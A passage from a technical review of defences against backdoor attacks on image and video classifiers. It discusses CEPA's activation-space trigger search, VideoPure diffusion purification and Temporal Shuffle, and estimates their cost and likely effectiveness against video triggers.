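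Li and colleagues' remark that UNICORN can't detect backdoors is also questionable, because Wang, Mei and colleagues use it to search every label for the likely target and report its detection accuracy in an appendix. Neither paper tests UNICORN on video.

### Searching inside the network

A trigger can look different in every input and still produce the same response inside the network. *CEPA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to search for a backdoor without assuming how the attacker added the trigger. Xi Li and George Kesidis worked on both *CEPA* and the Fourier attack.

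For a suspected target class t, CEPA gives each clean input x its own small change δₓ. It minimises the average of

−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²,

where pₜ is the probability the network gives to class t and f is now the output of one of its inner layers. The first term pushes every input towards class t. The second, weighted by λ, pushes all the changes to have the same effect, μ, on the inner layer. CEPA alternates between improving the individual changes and setting μ to their average effect.

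Different inputs usually need different internal changes to reach class t, unless t has a backdoor. In that case, the inputs can share the change that the trigger causes, which tends to be large. CEPA therefore looks for a class with an unusually large μ and little variation around it.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One of the four triggers on CIFAR-10 is a chessboard pattern that changes pixels by two grey levels. Like the Fourier trigger, it is faint and covers the whole picture. In the network's fifth layer, the size of μ gave the target class an anomaly index of 7.5, compared with 0.5 for an unpoisoned network. In the thirteenth layer, the index for the chessboard was 0.2, while one of the two measures gave the unpoisoned network 2.02, just over the threshold. The result can therefore depend on which layer is checked. The paper suggests checking several layers, but this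 also makes a false alarm on an unpoisoned network more likely.

On video, the search could change each clean clip in a way that varies over time, so it would cover the Fourier trigger, frame lag and many others. An early layer would also still have a time axis. *CEPA* mentions video transformers as a case where working in an inner layer helps, because that layer can be much smaller than the input. However, *CEPA*'s own search still has to adjust every pixel of every input.

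The search would be slow on video. With about 200 clean images, it took 40 hours on CIFAR-100 using one graphics card. A UCF-101 clip has 1,568 times as many values as a CIFAR image. If the running time grew in proportion, the same search would take about seven years on that card. This estimate is crude because it ignores differences between the networks. A defender could shorten the search by using more cards, fewer clips or smaller frames.

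A 2025 conference paper, *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space*, appears to describe the same detector. Its abstract reports that the detector compares favourably with published defences on a variety of attacks, but it does not mention video.

### Cleaning the clip before classification

An operator could try to remove any trigger from each clip before the classifier processes it, instead of looking for a backdoor. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned network.

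VideoPure uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into realistic video.

1. An encoder compresses the clip. A frame of 224 × 224 pixels shrinks from 150,528 values to 3,136.
2. The method moves the compressed clip part of the way towards noise, which covers up small alterations.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step. At each step, the method adjusts the result so that it stays close to the original video and moves smoothly.
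4. The classifier labels the result of every step, and the most common label wins.

Jiang and colleagues found that cleaning each frame separately with an image model gave weaker protection because it ignores how frames relate to one another, so keeping the time axis helped here too. However, the attacks they list for their evaluation are all adversarial examples, not backdoors.

VideoPure might well remove the Fourier trigger. Most of the trigger consists of faint stripes a few pixels wide, and a 48-fold compression is likely to lose much of that detail before the diffusion model runs. However, VideoPure predicts noise from the first frame, where the trigger is strongest, and carries that noise through the clip, which could make the trigger harder to remove. A white square or a stutter might survive too, because both can look like part of a realistic video.

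A test would have to count how many clips without a trigger the model assigns to the target class after they are cleaned. Li and colleagues' distortion tests left out this count.

Jiang and colleagues also describe an older defence, Temporal Shuffle, which puts a video's frames in random order. This should disrupt a trigger that depends on order, such as frame lag. It would leave the Fourier pattern within each frame intact, so it would not stop the backdoor if a single frame is enough to activate it. Jiang and colleagues say that this and other earlier video defences become much weaker when the attacker knows about them.

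### Defences built for video backdoors

A limited search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no backdoor defence designed for ordinary video classifiers. Recent work has mostly extended the attacks to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues list attacks on text-to-video generators and on object detectors, including one that makes a detector report many false objects and another that stops it from finding real ones.

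Wu and colleagues tested two existing detectors on their backdoored video generator, using 100 triggered and 100 ordinary samples. Both detectors were designed for diffusion models in general. At a stated false-alarm rate of 5%, T2IShield caught 50% of the triggered samples and UFID caught 18%. Triggers that combined a movement command with another kind of input were even harder to detect.

Some of these attacks may leave traces that a defence could find by comparing frames over time. Shuai and colleagues' attack on a driving model uses training clips in which a delivery rider appears in the input frames but not in the frames the model has to predict. A filter could look for objects that vanish exactly where the input frames end, although real riders also pass out of view.
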